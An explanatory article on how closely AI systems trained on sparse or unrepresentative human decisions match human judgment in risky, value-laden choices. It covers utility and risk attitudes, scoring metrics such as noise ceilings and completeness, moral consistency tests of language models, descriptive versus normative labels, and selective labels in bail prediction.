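# How well AI systems trained on limited data match human judgment in risky, value-laden decisions

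## What risky, value-laden judgment is and what it means to match it

A decision is risky when the person making it cannot know beforehand how it will turn out, and value-laden when people can reasonably disagree about which outcomes matter more. Many decisions are both, such as whether to have an operation, who should receive a donated kidney, or whether to put savings in shares or a deposit account. Computer systems now advise on such decisions and sometimes make them, and their developers often want them to judge as people do. A common method is to train a system on recorded human decisions, but the records may be few, and the people who made the decisions may not resemble those the system will serve. How closely the system can match human judgment also depends partly on what "human judgment" means.

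### Beliefs and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents along with its critics, a person's beliefs and her desires or values together determine what she chooses. Beliefs concern what may happen and how likely it is, and values concern how much each outcome would matter. The statistician Leonard Savage built this separation into his 1954 theory, in which people have beliefs about states of the world, which they cannot control, such as rain, and desires about outcomes, such as a miserable wet walk.

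*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) gives the example of a choice between an 85% chance of winning $1,000, with a 15% chance of winning nothing, and a sure $800. The chances are given, so the person choosing only has to judge how much $1,000, $800 and nothing matter to them. Two people who accept the 85% can still choose differently without either being wrong about the world.

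Researchers often ask people to choose which of two briefly described patients should get a kidney, as the interviewers did in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Suppose one patient is 35, has waited a year, and can expect twenty more years of life from the transplant. The other is 60, has waited six years, and can expect nine. These life expectancies are beliefs that better medical evidence could correct. How many extra years of life outweigh five extra years of waiting is a question of value, which survival statistics can't settle. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) lists both estimated survival after the transplant and waiting time among the factors in American kidney allocation. Some people defend other principles, such as treating individuals equally and putting the worst off first,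 both of which *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) mentions.

The two examples also differ in where the probabilities come from. In a lottery they are given, which economists call choice under risk. For the kidney, doctors must estimate them from whatever data they trust, which economists call choice under uncertainty. A system that disagrees with a surgeon about the kidney may therefore disagree with her about the patients' prospects, about what matters, or both.

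### Expected value, utility and attitudes to risk

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the gamble above, it is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850, which is $50 more than the sure $800. Someone who still takes the $800 is risk averse, meaning she prefers a sure outcome to a gamble of equal or higher expected value. Someone who prefers a gamble of equal or lower expected value to a sure outcome is risk seeking.

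Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people weigh the subjective value of money, its utility, and that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. This could explain why someone would give up $50 on average to avoid the gamble. For example, if utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $800 has a utility of √800, or about 28.3, and the gamble has 0.85 × √1,000, or about 26.9, so the sure sum has the higher utility. A person with this utility curve would trade the gamble for any sure sum above $722.50. The probability-weighted average of a gamble's utilities is its expected utility, and the standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

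Utility functions can also be used to measure how risk averse a person is. In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, the risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) uses the standard measure, −U″(x)/U′(x), where U is the utility function, U′ is its slope and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The measure is zero for a straight line and 1/(2x) for a square root, so a person with a square-root utility function becomes less risk averse as the amount x grows. This fits Bernoulli's idea that wealth reduces aversion to risk.

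Risky, value-laden judgments need not involve money. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a mushroom that is probably (0.8) a delicious paddy straw and possibly (0.2) a deadly death cap. If a good meal counts as +1, hunger as −1 and death as −100, eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, compared with −1 for going hungry, so one should leave it alone even though it is probably harmless. Either of two changes would make eating the better choice. With 99% confidence that the mushroom is a paddy straw, the expected utility of eating rises to −0.01. With the original odds but death counted as only −5, it rises to −0.2. Both diners would eat the mushroom, so an onlooker could not tell from the choice alone that only the second has unusual values.

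Loss aversion is a separate idea: a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size, so a person might refuse to stake $10 on a fair coin unless she stood to win $30. Bernoulli's curve cannot easily explain that refusal. Someone with $10,000 and square-root utility would accept the bet for a prize of $10.01, because the curve is almost straight at that scale. To account for the refusal, Kahneman and Tversky measured value as gains and losses from the person's current position, and made the curve steeper for losses. Their full account, prospect theory, also changes how probabilities are weighted.

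Whether risk aversion is one of a person's values is disputed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and both put their chance of a table there at 50%. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the dull one. By stipulation they share beliefs and utilities, so Clatterbuck and colleagues treat attitude to risk as a third ingredient of choice. They mention the objection that Kate simply values a reliable dinner more than Nate does, which would make the difference one of utilities, but they prefer to keep risk attitude separate. On either account, a system meant to match Kate needs information about her that no fact about restaurants could supply. Paté-Cornell writes more broadly that facts are generally verifiable, whereas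 there is no "right" risk attitude.

### Whose judgment is the target

If values differ from person to person, a system cannot match "human judgment" in general. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys attempts to make language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reflect the variety of human preferences. Wu and Bodhwani ask that every claim of success state whose preferences define it. The target may be one person, the majority of a group, the spread of views across a population, or a body of experts.

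A system can match human judgment in one sense but not another, even in a single choice problem, meaning one decision put to people or to a model. Suppose that a hundred members of the public see the two kidney patients and sixty pick the younger. The choice proportion, the share of people who pick that option, is 60%. A system that always picks the younger patient agrees with the majority and with sixty of the hundred individuals, but its choices don't reflect the views of the other forty. A system that picks the younger patient at random 60% of the time reproduces the choice proportion, but it agrees with a randomly chosen member of the public only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If eight of ten transplant physicians would pick the older patient, both systems would agree with a randomly chosen physician less than half the time.

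Which target makes sense depends on the use. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that matching the spread is especially important when researchers want a model to stand in for a population in social science. It also describes an artificial agent that learned to propose ways to share money in a small economic game by maximizing simulated votes; for that agent, the majority was the natural target. A hospital with one kidney to place has little use for an answer that changes from day to day. Physicians are the obvious authority on how long a transplant is likely to last, but they have much less authority over how to trade years of life against years of waiting, so a designer might reasonably take the probabilities from them and the weights from someone else.

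Weights from several people are hard to combine. A person's utilities record how she ranks and spaces outcomes relative to one another, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they cannot be compared between people without further assumptions. Two people can have the same utility for their best options even if one sees hers as a dream come true and the other sees his as merely the best of a bad lot. A system that averages utilities across a population therefore has to assume how one person's scale compares with another's.

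A model can also match a population's overall preferences while being wrong about each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, so half of the population prefers A. A model that swaps the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second, still gets the overall figure right. Similarly, matching one person's judgment does not mean matching a population's, or vice versa.

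### Predicting people, deciding as they would, deciding well

Even with the target settled, "matching" can mean different things. The oldest distinction in the field, which Kahneman and Tversky open their article with, is between descriptive questions about the beliefs and preferences people actually have and normative questions about what it would be rational to choose. Automated systems need a finer distinction, between predicting a person's decision and making it on their behalf.

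A system that predicts people's decisions succeeds when its forecasts are accurate. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call this a forward model, which predicts what people will do from assumptions about what they believe and want. An inverse model infers people's beliefs and goals from their actions. A hospital might use a forward model to estimate how many patients will refuse a biopsy. If many refuse because they misread a percentage, a good forecast accounts for that error.

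A system that makes the decision a person would make has to choose one option. Clatterbuck and colleagues call such a system a proxy, designed to replicate its user's attitude to risk. They contrast it with an off-the-shelf tool, whose developers set or tightly limit that attitude so that the tool achieves desirable outcomes. The decision a person would make is ambiguous when she has misunderstood the facts. A patient who misreads a percentage would refuse the biopsy, but she might well accept it if someone explained the number. The proxy's designer has to decide whether to copy her beliefs as well as her values, or only her values.

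Matching a person's judgment is also different from making good decisions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes how a person should act given her beliefs and goals from what she should believe and what she should desire. Someone can act well given her beliefs and goals even if those goals are bad, and a system that matches her perfectly will pursue them for her. A good decision can also have a bad result. In an example from the same text, a doctor recommends a smallpox vaccination for an infant during an outbreak, knowing that about one child in a million dies of the vaccine. The infant dies, but the recommendation was still sound given what the doctor knew.

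It is easy to confuse the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome. Paté-Cornell describes a patient whose biopsy was negative but whose scan remained slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test, apparently based on risks in the general population. The patient declined because she was less risk averse than the system and knew more about her own health and family history. Twenty-five years later she is free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell concludes that the decision turned out to be right. The good outcome is weak evidence for that. A stronger reason to think she decided well is that she relied on her own information, a second medical opinion and her own tolerance for risk, which would have been equally good grounds even if the outcome had been bad.

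### Learning from too few decisions, or from the wrong ones

Developers train these systems by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of recorded decisions. They hold back some of the records, called the test set, and check the model's answers on those to see whether it has learned anything general. A model is overfitting if it fits quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

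Overfitting is the typical danger of sparse data, meaning too few recorded decisions to learn the pattern reliably. The possible decisions about people quickly outnumber those on record. If each kidney patient is described by only four features, such as age, waiting time, health and number of dependents, with five levels for each, there are 625 possible patients and 195,000 possible pairs to choose between. Fifty recorded choices cover only a tiny fraction of these pairs, and a model can explain those fifty in many ways that give different predictions for the rest. More choices of the same kind would rule out most of these explanations.

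Data are unrepresentative when the people, problems or circumstances in the record differ from those where the system will be used. Suppose again that 60% of the public would pick the younger patient, but that only medical students answered and 40% of them chose that patient. Increasing the sample from 100 students to 10,000 would shrink the margin of error from about ten percentage points to about one, but the estimate would still be about 20 points below the public's 60%.

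The mismatch can lie in the respondents, the circumstances, or the problems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that drawing annotators (people who label or rate examples for training) disproportionately from certain demographic groups is a source of bias. Paté-Cornell warns that a system's advice may reflect decisions that crowds made in the past in a different environment. Ho and Griffiths note that a system trained in one domain may have difficulty in a neighboring one.

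An analyst can address unrepresentative data by collecting different data or by making a justified correction. If a survey contains too many students, for example, the analyst can estimate each group's answers separately and weight them by the group's true share of the population. This works only for groups that appear in the data, and finer groups leave fewer respondents for each estimate, so the correction can leave the analyst with sparse data.

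Developers who have few human decisions to train on often start by pretraining a model on other, usually much larger, data, such as general text or the output of a psychological theory. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the smaller set of decisions they care about. Pretraining can make up for sparse data by ruling out implausible patterns before fine-tuning begins. But the model also picks up the peculiarities of the pretraining data, and fine-tuning on the medical students' answers will pull it toward medical students' judgments. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this, because if developers hold back a fifth of the students' answers and the model predicts them well, the result shows only that it can predict medical students.

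## How agreement between a model and people is scored

Developers have to decide what counts as agreeing with the people in a test set, and that decision can reverse the models' ranking. In the earlier example, sixty of a hundred members of the public gave the kidney to the younger patient. The table scores three models on that choice. One always picks the younger patient, and the other two choose randomly, with a 90% and a 60% chance respectively of picking the younger patient.

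| Chance that the model picks the younger patient | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with a randomly chosen person | Squared error on the choice proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 0 |

The model that always picks the younger patient ranks first on both kinds of agreement and last on squared error. Agreement with individuals rises linearly with the model's chance of giving the more popular answer, peaking when that chance is 100%. Training a model for accuracy on individual decisions therefore pushes it toward always giving the majority answer, even when the majority is only 51%. Training for agreement with the majority has the same effect, and this measure also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. Squared error is smallest when the model's probability of giving an answer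 equals the share of people who gave it.

Many data sets hold only one answer per choice problem, so there is no proportion to compare the model with. Developers can instead have the model output a probability and penalize it by the squared difference between that probability and each person's answer, coded as 1 or 0. If a share p of people would pick the option and the model outputs q, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). For the kidney choice, this is 0.24 if the model outputs 60% and 0.40 if it outputs 100%. The difference is 0.16, as in the table. The remaining 0.24 comes from disagreement among people and is there whatever probability the model outputs.

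Explained variance, or R², is one minus the ratio of a model's squared error to the squared error from predicting the average human proportion for every problem. Suppose that 50%, 60% and 70% of people pick the first option in three problems, and a model predicts 20%, 40% and 60%. Its squared errors add up to 0.14, against 0.02 for a constant prediction of 60%, so R² is 1 − 7 = −6. But the predictions increase linearly with the human proportions, so the squared correlation, which researchers also often call explained variance, is 1. R² also depends on how much the human proportions vary across the chosen problems. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives an R² of 75% if the proportions have a variance of 0.04, but only 20% if the variance is 0.0125.

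When people can give more than two answers, researchers can measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's. Suppose 50% of respondents pick the younger patient, 30% pick the older and 20% prefer to flip a coin, while a model picks the younger 60% of the time, the older 40%, and never flips. An analyst who drops the coin flips will find a close match, because 62.5% of the remaining people chose the younger patient, compared with 60% for the model. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps, is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match people's. A stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because the model never gives an answer that some people gave. For ratings on a scale, the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far answers must move, so mistaking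 a 1 for a 5 counts four times as much as mistaking it for a 2.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* reports agreement with the majority, differences in choice frequencies, and the rate of indecision, which is low in language models. Across fourteen choices between patients, minority answers made up 17.3% of human responses but only 0.2% to 6.2% of model responses, depending on the model. A model can agree with the majority on most problems and still greatly understate how much people disagree.

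### Noise ceilings and human baselines

Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because the human figures are estimates. Suppose 60% of the public would pick the younger patient, and researchers ask 25 people. The proportion they observe will vary around 60% with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, or 0.24/25 = 0.0096, so it will typically miss by about ten percentage points. A model that predicts 60% will therefore have a squared error of 0.0096 on average, and no model can expect to do better on fresh answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling, although for a measure of error it is a minimum.

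The floor can hide most of the difference between two models. If one has a mean squared error of 0.015 on such problems and another has 0.012, the second looks only a fifth better. Subtracting the floor of 0.0096 from each leaves 0.0054 and 0.0024, so the second model's real error is less than half the first's. With 100 respondents per problem, the floor would fall to 0.0024. The floor also depends on how divided people are. With 25 respondents, it is 0.01 for an even split and 0.0036 for a 90/10 split, so a model will look worse on contested problems even if it is equally close to the truth on every problem.

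Accuracy on individual decisions has a different ceiling. If people split 60/40 on a question, the ceiling is 60%, and asking more people will not raise it because the disagreement is real. A model could do better only with information about the respondents, such as how each answered other questions.

A score can also be compared with a human baseline, which is how well one person predicts another. Two randomly chosen members of the public agree about which patient should get the kidney 52% of the time. The model that always picks the younger patient agrees with 60% of the public, so it beats this baseline without using any information about individuals. A fairer comparison would have people guess what others chose, since anyone who knows which patient most people choose can also reach 60%.

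Comparisons with experts need a correction for chance agreement. Two officials who each approve 90% of applications will agree on 82% of them even if they decide independently (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When a model is meant to match one person's judgment, the natural baseline is how often she gives the same answer when researchers repeat the question.

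### Completeness

A single number can show where a model stands between a crude guess and the best possible prediction. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a model's completeness as

(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

Fudenberg and colleagues calculated completeness using 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the smallest sure payment they would take instead of each of 50 gambles. The baseline, which predicts that people value a gamble at its expected value, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory reduced this to 99.67, and a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory reduced it to 67.38. For the best achievable error, they used a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each gamble in the training data. Its error was 65.58. Prospect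 theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, compared with 11% for expected utility theory.

Almost all of the 67.38 error arises because students disagreed about what the same gamble was worth, although the figure looks poor by itself. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that R² would not reveal this, because one model's R² does not show the best possible R². Accounting for the best achievable error can also change a comparison. A model of how people play unfamiliar games predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another, but its completeness was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because the best achievable error also fell, from 41% in the first set to 34% in the second.

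The 95% figure applies to those 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes, and to models that make the same prediction for everyone on each gamble. Different problems or more information about each student could change this figure. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a related ratio, normalized transfer error, for models tested on data from a new source.

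Sparse data cause a more serious problem. The lookup table works well on the Zurich data because it averages about 160 training answers for each gamble. With only four, noise in the averages would raise its error to about 81. If prospect theory's error stayed near 67, its completeness would then exceed 160%, which makes no sense. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that lookup tables do not suit most data from outside the laboratory, and describes using the error of a flexible machine-learning algorithm to approximate the best achievable error. If the algorithm's error is higher than the best achievable, the model under test will look more complete than it is.

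Fudenberg and colleagues also concede that prospect theory might score well partly because it is flexible enough to fit many patterns. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, that tests for this by measuring how well a model can approximate artificial data sets. If a model fits artificial data about as well as real data, its good fit to the real data is weak evidence that it has captured anything particular to people. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) applies the same check to language models. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring a theory on all the predictions it permits, not just those of its best-fitting version, so that a theory loses credit for allowing bad predictions.

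### Tests that need no human answers

When human answers are scarce, researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five language models make transitive moral choices. Choices are transitive if a model that treats A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, also treats A as worse than C. If a model's choices aren't transitive, no ranking of wrongs can explain them.

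Each question described violations of two moral principles, and the model had to say which was worse. One question paired a boy who lays traps to kill stray cats with an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The seven principles, which include physical care, fairness and loyalty, make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues took the descriptions from an earlier study and used its ratings of wrongness to sort them into six levels of severity. They presented all 21 pairs at each level in both orders, which gave 60 choice sets across the five models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could read off the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" without asking each question repeatedly.

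A single ranking fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 sets, in the weak sense that the model gave the higher-ranked wrong at least a 50% probability in every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the required probability was 90%. Thirteen sets fitted a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew a complete ranking at random before each answer. Chance would produce far fewer than 36 successes, since coin flips would yield a consistent ranking of seven principles only 0.24% of the time.

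However, reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the most serious wrong to the second-least serious in Grok 4.1 Fast's ranking. People's moral judgments also shift with the order of presentation, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effect is larger in models.

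When the researchers pooled the answers from each model's twelve sets, four of the five models showed a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had put the same two wrongs at the top and bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. A study that pools answers before comparing them with people's could therefore report that a model closely matches people, based on a ranking the model didn't produce in any of its sets.

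All five models answered without a reasoning step, and models that reason first might be more consistent. But consistency alone would not make them agree with people, since a model that always ranked disloyalty above cruelty would pass the consistency test.

### When people approve of a model's answers

Researchers can also ask people to judge a model's answers directly. In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's, and in one variant they say which is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on 286 American adults in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of the answers from 68 university students.

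Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified it more than half the time, perhaps partly because GPT-4's passages seemed better.

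Neither result shows that GPT-4 decides as people do. In the example Aharoni and colleagues print, the student and GPT-4 both condemn an armed robbery, so a participant who prefers GPT-4's passage is choosing between explanations of the same judgment.

A later experiment shows that raters can prefer a model's answers to people's even when the model's decisions differ from theirs. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts, with reasons, on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models from the GPT-3.5 family, and had 153 new participants rate them. In dilemmas that involved harming someone personally, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, raters agreed more with the answers of the newer of the two models than with the human ones, although that model endorsed such acts less often than people did.

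This result could arise partly because a model that always gives the majority answer leaves out the minority view, while people's answers include it. Suppose 60% of people would refuse to push the man, and each rater agrees only with verdicts that match her own. Raters will then agree with the human answers 52% of the time on average, and with a model that always refuses 60% of the time, whatever its reasons.

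Ratings also depend on who raters think wrote an answer. In Garcia and colleagues' study, participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other, and they agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine, whether or not a machine had written them. Approval may still be a reasonable measure of whether people will accept a model's advice. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people might accept harmful advice uncritically if it sounds better than their own reasoning.

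### One model and many people

Many of these comparisons set repeated answers from one model against single answers from many people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* ran its fourteen choices sixty times on each model and compared the distribution of answers with the human one. The paper justifies this by arguing that users commonly ask a single model for recommendations repeatedly, so the spread of its answers matters in practice. The comparison also makes sense if the goal is to forecast what proportion of people will choose an option, because the forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

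Treating the sixty runs as sixty respondents is much harder to defend. More runs describe one model under one prompt more precisely, but they do not add people with different values. The spread of answers also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. In *The Moral Turing Test*, an earlier account of their experiment, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) explain that they set it to 0.7 to keep the variation similar to that among people. A model that picks the younger patient 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that a change as trivial as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also change models' answers, which is hard to describe as a difference of moral opinion.

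A model can match every choice proportion without resembling the population it is compared with. Suppose 60% of the public favor the younger patient in both of two decisions about who gets a kidney, and the other 40% favor the older patient in both. A model that answers each question independently, with a 60% chance of picking the younger patient, will match both proportions. But it will pick the younger patient once and the older patient once in 48% of its runs, which nobody in the public does. Comparing each run's full set of answers with each person's would reveal the difference.

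The transitivity test gives evidence of this kind of mismatch. If each person in a population chose by her own fixed ranking of wrongs, the population's choice proportions would fit a mixture of rankings. In 47 of the 60 sets that Wasson and colleagues tested, the model's probabilities did not fit any mixture of rankings, so they could not have come from such a population. Real people make mistakes and change their minds, so their choices might not fit perfectly either, but the result counts against reading a model's varied answers as the views of many consistent individuals.

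## How recorded human decisions mislead the systems trained on them

A model can score well against recorded human answers and still wrongly predict what people would decide, because the record may be unsuitable for that purpose. The developers may have asked people a different question from the one the system must answer. Earlier decisions may have hidden the outcomes the system should predict, or the people who answered may differ from those whose judgment matters. As with the medical students' answers, a test set drawn from the same record won't reveal the problem.

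### Asking about features instead of violations

Suppose an online forum bans obscene language and wants a model to enforce the ban. Its developers could ask annotators the factual question of whether each comment contains obscene language, then have a program apply the rule to these descriptive labels. Or they could show annotators the rule and ask them to judge whether each comment breaks it, which produces normative labels. Descriptive labels are convenient because developers can reuse them for any rule that mentions obscenity.

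*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two methods lead to the same verdicts. The researchers invented a dress code for offices and schools, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a dog broke the dog code if it was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each of the four settings, and twenty people labeled every item in each condition. The labelers were American and Canadian workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

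In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant found at least one. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then said which features were present.

The two conditions would have differed only by chance if people judged violations simply by checking for the features, but the descriptive condition produced more violations in all four settings. On average, the share of participants whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the descriptive condition for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Participants also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they knew the rule.

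The average gap, regardless of direction, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Chance inflates these figures, because two groups of 20 people drawn from the same evenly divided population would differ by 12.5 points on average. The gaps' consistent direction is better evidence, since chance gaps in opposite directions largely cancel out over 2,000 items.

The gap was widest on contested items. Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately and found a statistically significant difference for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. The share rose to 63% among meals on which at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. With only 20 people per condition, each test could detect only a large gap, so the two groups probably differed on more items. However, the researchers had chosen items in which at least one feature was arguably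 present. A forum's ordinary comments would include more clear cases, so the average gap would probably be smaller.

### Whether judgment splits into facts and a rule

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is a holistic process that developers cannot neatly divide into finding facts and applying a rule. Several simpler explanations could also account for the gap they found, and their experiments rule out some of these better than others.

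Lack of context doesn't explain most of the gap between the descriptive and normative labels. People who know the rule may have more context, which can change their answers, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not do so for a night out. To test this, the researchers ran a third condition, in which participants answered the descriptive questions after reading a phrase about the purpose, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still implied more violations than the normative labels did, and the two differed significantly for as many as half of the contested items. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. However, participants learn less from one phrase about purpose than from reading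 the rule.

The wording and order of the questions don't seem to explain the gap either. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. Both checks used only a sample of the items, so they could have missed small effects. The gap also remained after the researchers controlled for demographics, which they knew for some participants.

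Combining three answers in the descriptive condition could also contribute to the gap. Someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will wrongly report at least one of three 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and the program will count a violation each time. A person giving a single verdict has only one chance to make that mistake. Participants in the normative condition reported individual features less often, which seems to count against this explanation, but someone who has just called a meal acceptable has a reason to deny that it contains much fried food. The check on question order is more useful evidence. If errors on the three features had caused the gap, asking about the features first should have raised the number of violations, because a participant who had reported a feature would have to contradict herself to give a lenient verdict.

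Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants may weigh errors differently in the two conditions. A wrong description harms nobody, but a wrong finding of violation might, so people give the item the benefit of the doubt. Suppose someone thinks a wrongful finding is twice as bad as a missed violation. She should find a violation only if she is more than two-thirds sure, because at two-thirds the two errors have equal expected harm (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1). If she is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short, she will describe it as short but still allow it.

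On this account, judgment splits into parts, but the program leaves out the value people place on avoiding each kind of error. Developers could then correct much of the problem by asking annotators how sure they are and raising the cutoff for a violation. That wouldn't work if people instead applied a different idea of "short" when giving a verdict. The results don't show which explanation is right. The gap was larger for plates of food than for people's clothing and comments, which is surprising if fear of harming someone causes it, though the features in the meal policy may also have been vaguer. In *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises.

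### What models learn from the wrong question

The gap between descriptive and normative labels also appears in models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues started with networks pretrained on general images or online comments, fine-tuned one set on the descriptive labels and another on the normative labels, and tested both on held-out items with normative labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate than those trained on normative labels and wrongly classified more items as violations.

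The researchers found that switching to descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the normative labels or discarding 50% to 95% of them. Training and validation used about 28,000 labels in each setting, so 1,400 to 14,000 normative labels were as useful as 28,000 descriptive ones. For comments, using a larger network improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller network on normative labels improved it by 5.5%. However, results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and the improvement from normative labels was not always statistically significant.

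Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing a model on normative labels from the setting where it will be used. They also suggest training a model on descriptive labels first, then fine-tuning it on normative ones. If a small number of normative labels is enough, this could remedy the problem without collecting a full new set.

Normative labels are the better target for a system meant to match people's verdicts, which may or may not be good. A school that adopted its meal policy to keep fried food off the menu might prefer the stricter model, even though its staff would allow more meals. Some designers might prefer descriptive labels for a different reason, hoping that a model trained on "just the facts" will avoid human prejudice. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that factual labels can be biased too. Rearrest records, for example, are a biased measure of who reoffends.

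### When past decisions hide the outcomes

In the United States, judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail, often with the help of statistical tools that predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime if released. Developers build these tools from past cases, but only the defendants who were released had a chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as censoring, because past decisions hide outcomes that the tool should predict. Researchers call it the selective labels problem, and it occurs well beyond criminal justice. A bank learns who repays only from the loans it grants, and a hospital learns how long a transplanted kidney lasts only from the patients it chose to receive one.

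Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 140 (20%) fail to appear in court. If the judge had released everyone, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 14%, if the other 300 had all appeared, to 44%, if none of them had. A million cases with the same proportions would leave the same 30-point range, because its width equals the share of defendants whose outcome nobody saw.

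A model that only copies judges' decisions can be trained without these outcomes, since every case has a decision. But without them, nobody can tell whether a judge who detains many people is right about how dangerous those people are, wrong about it, or especially unwilling to take risks.

Every way of filling the gap relies on an assumption. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five on 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania, where 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, mainly because of rare events such as escape or death. Four of the five are easy to apply to the 1,000 defendants:

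| Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption | Estimated failure rate if the judge released everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their recorded outcomes | All would have appeared | 14% |
| Count every detention as a failure | None would have appeared | 44% |
| Leave them out | They resemble released defendants in general | 20% |
| Reweight released defendants by their chance of release | They resemble released defendants with the same recorded features | 24% |

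Calculating the 24% requires knowing which defendants had earlier convictions. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants did. The judge released 450 of the 500 without convictions, and 45 of them failed to appear. She released 250 of the 500 with convictions, and 95 of them failed to appear. Reweighting counts each released defendant without convictions 1.11 times (500/450) and each one with convictions twice (500/250). The weighted number of failures is 50 + 190 = 240, or 24% of 1,000.

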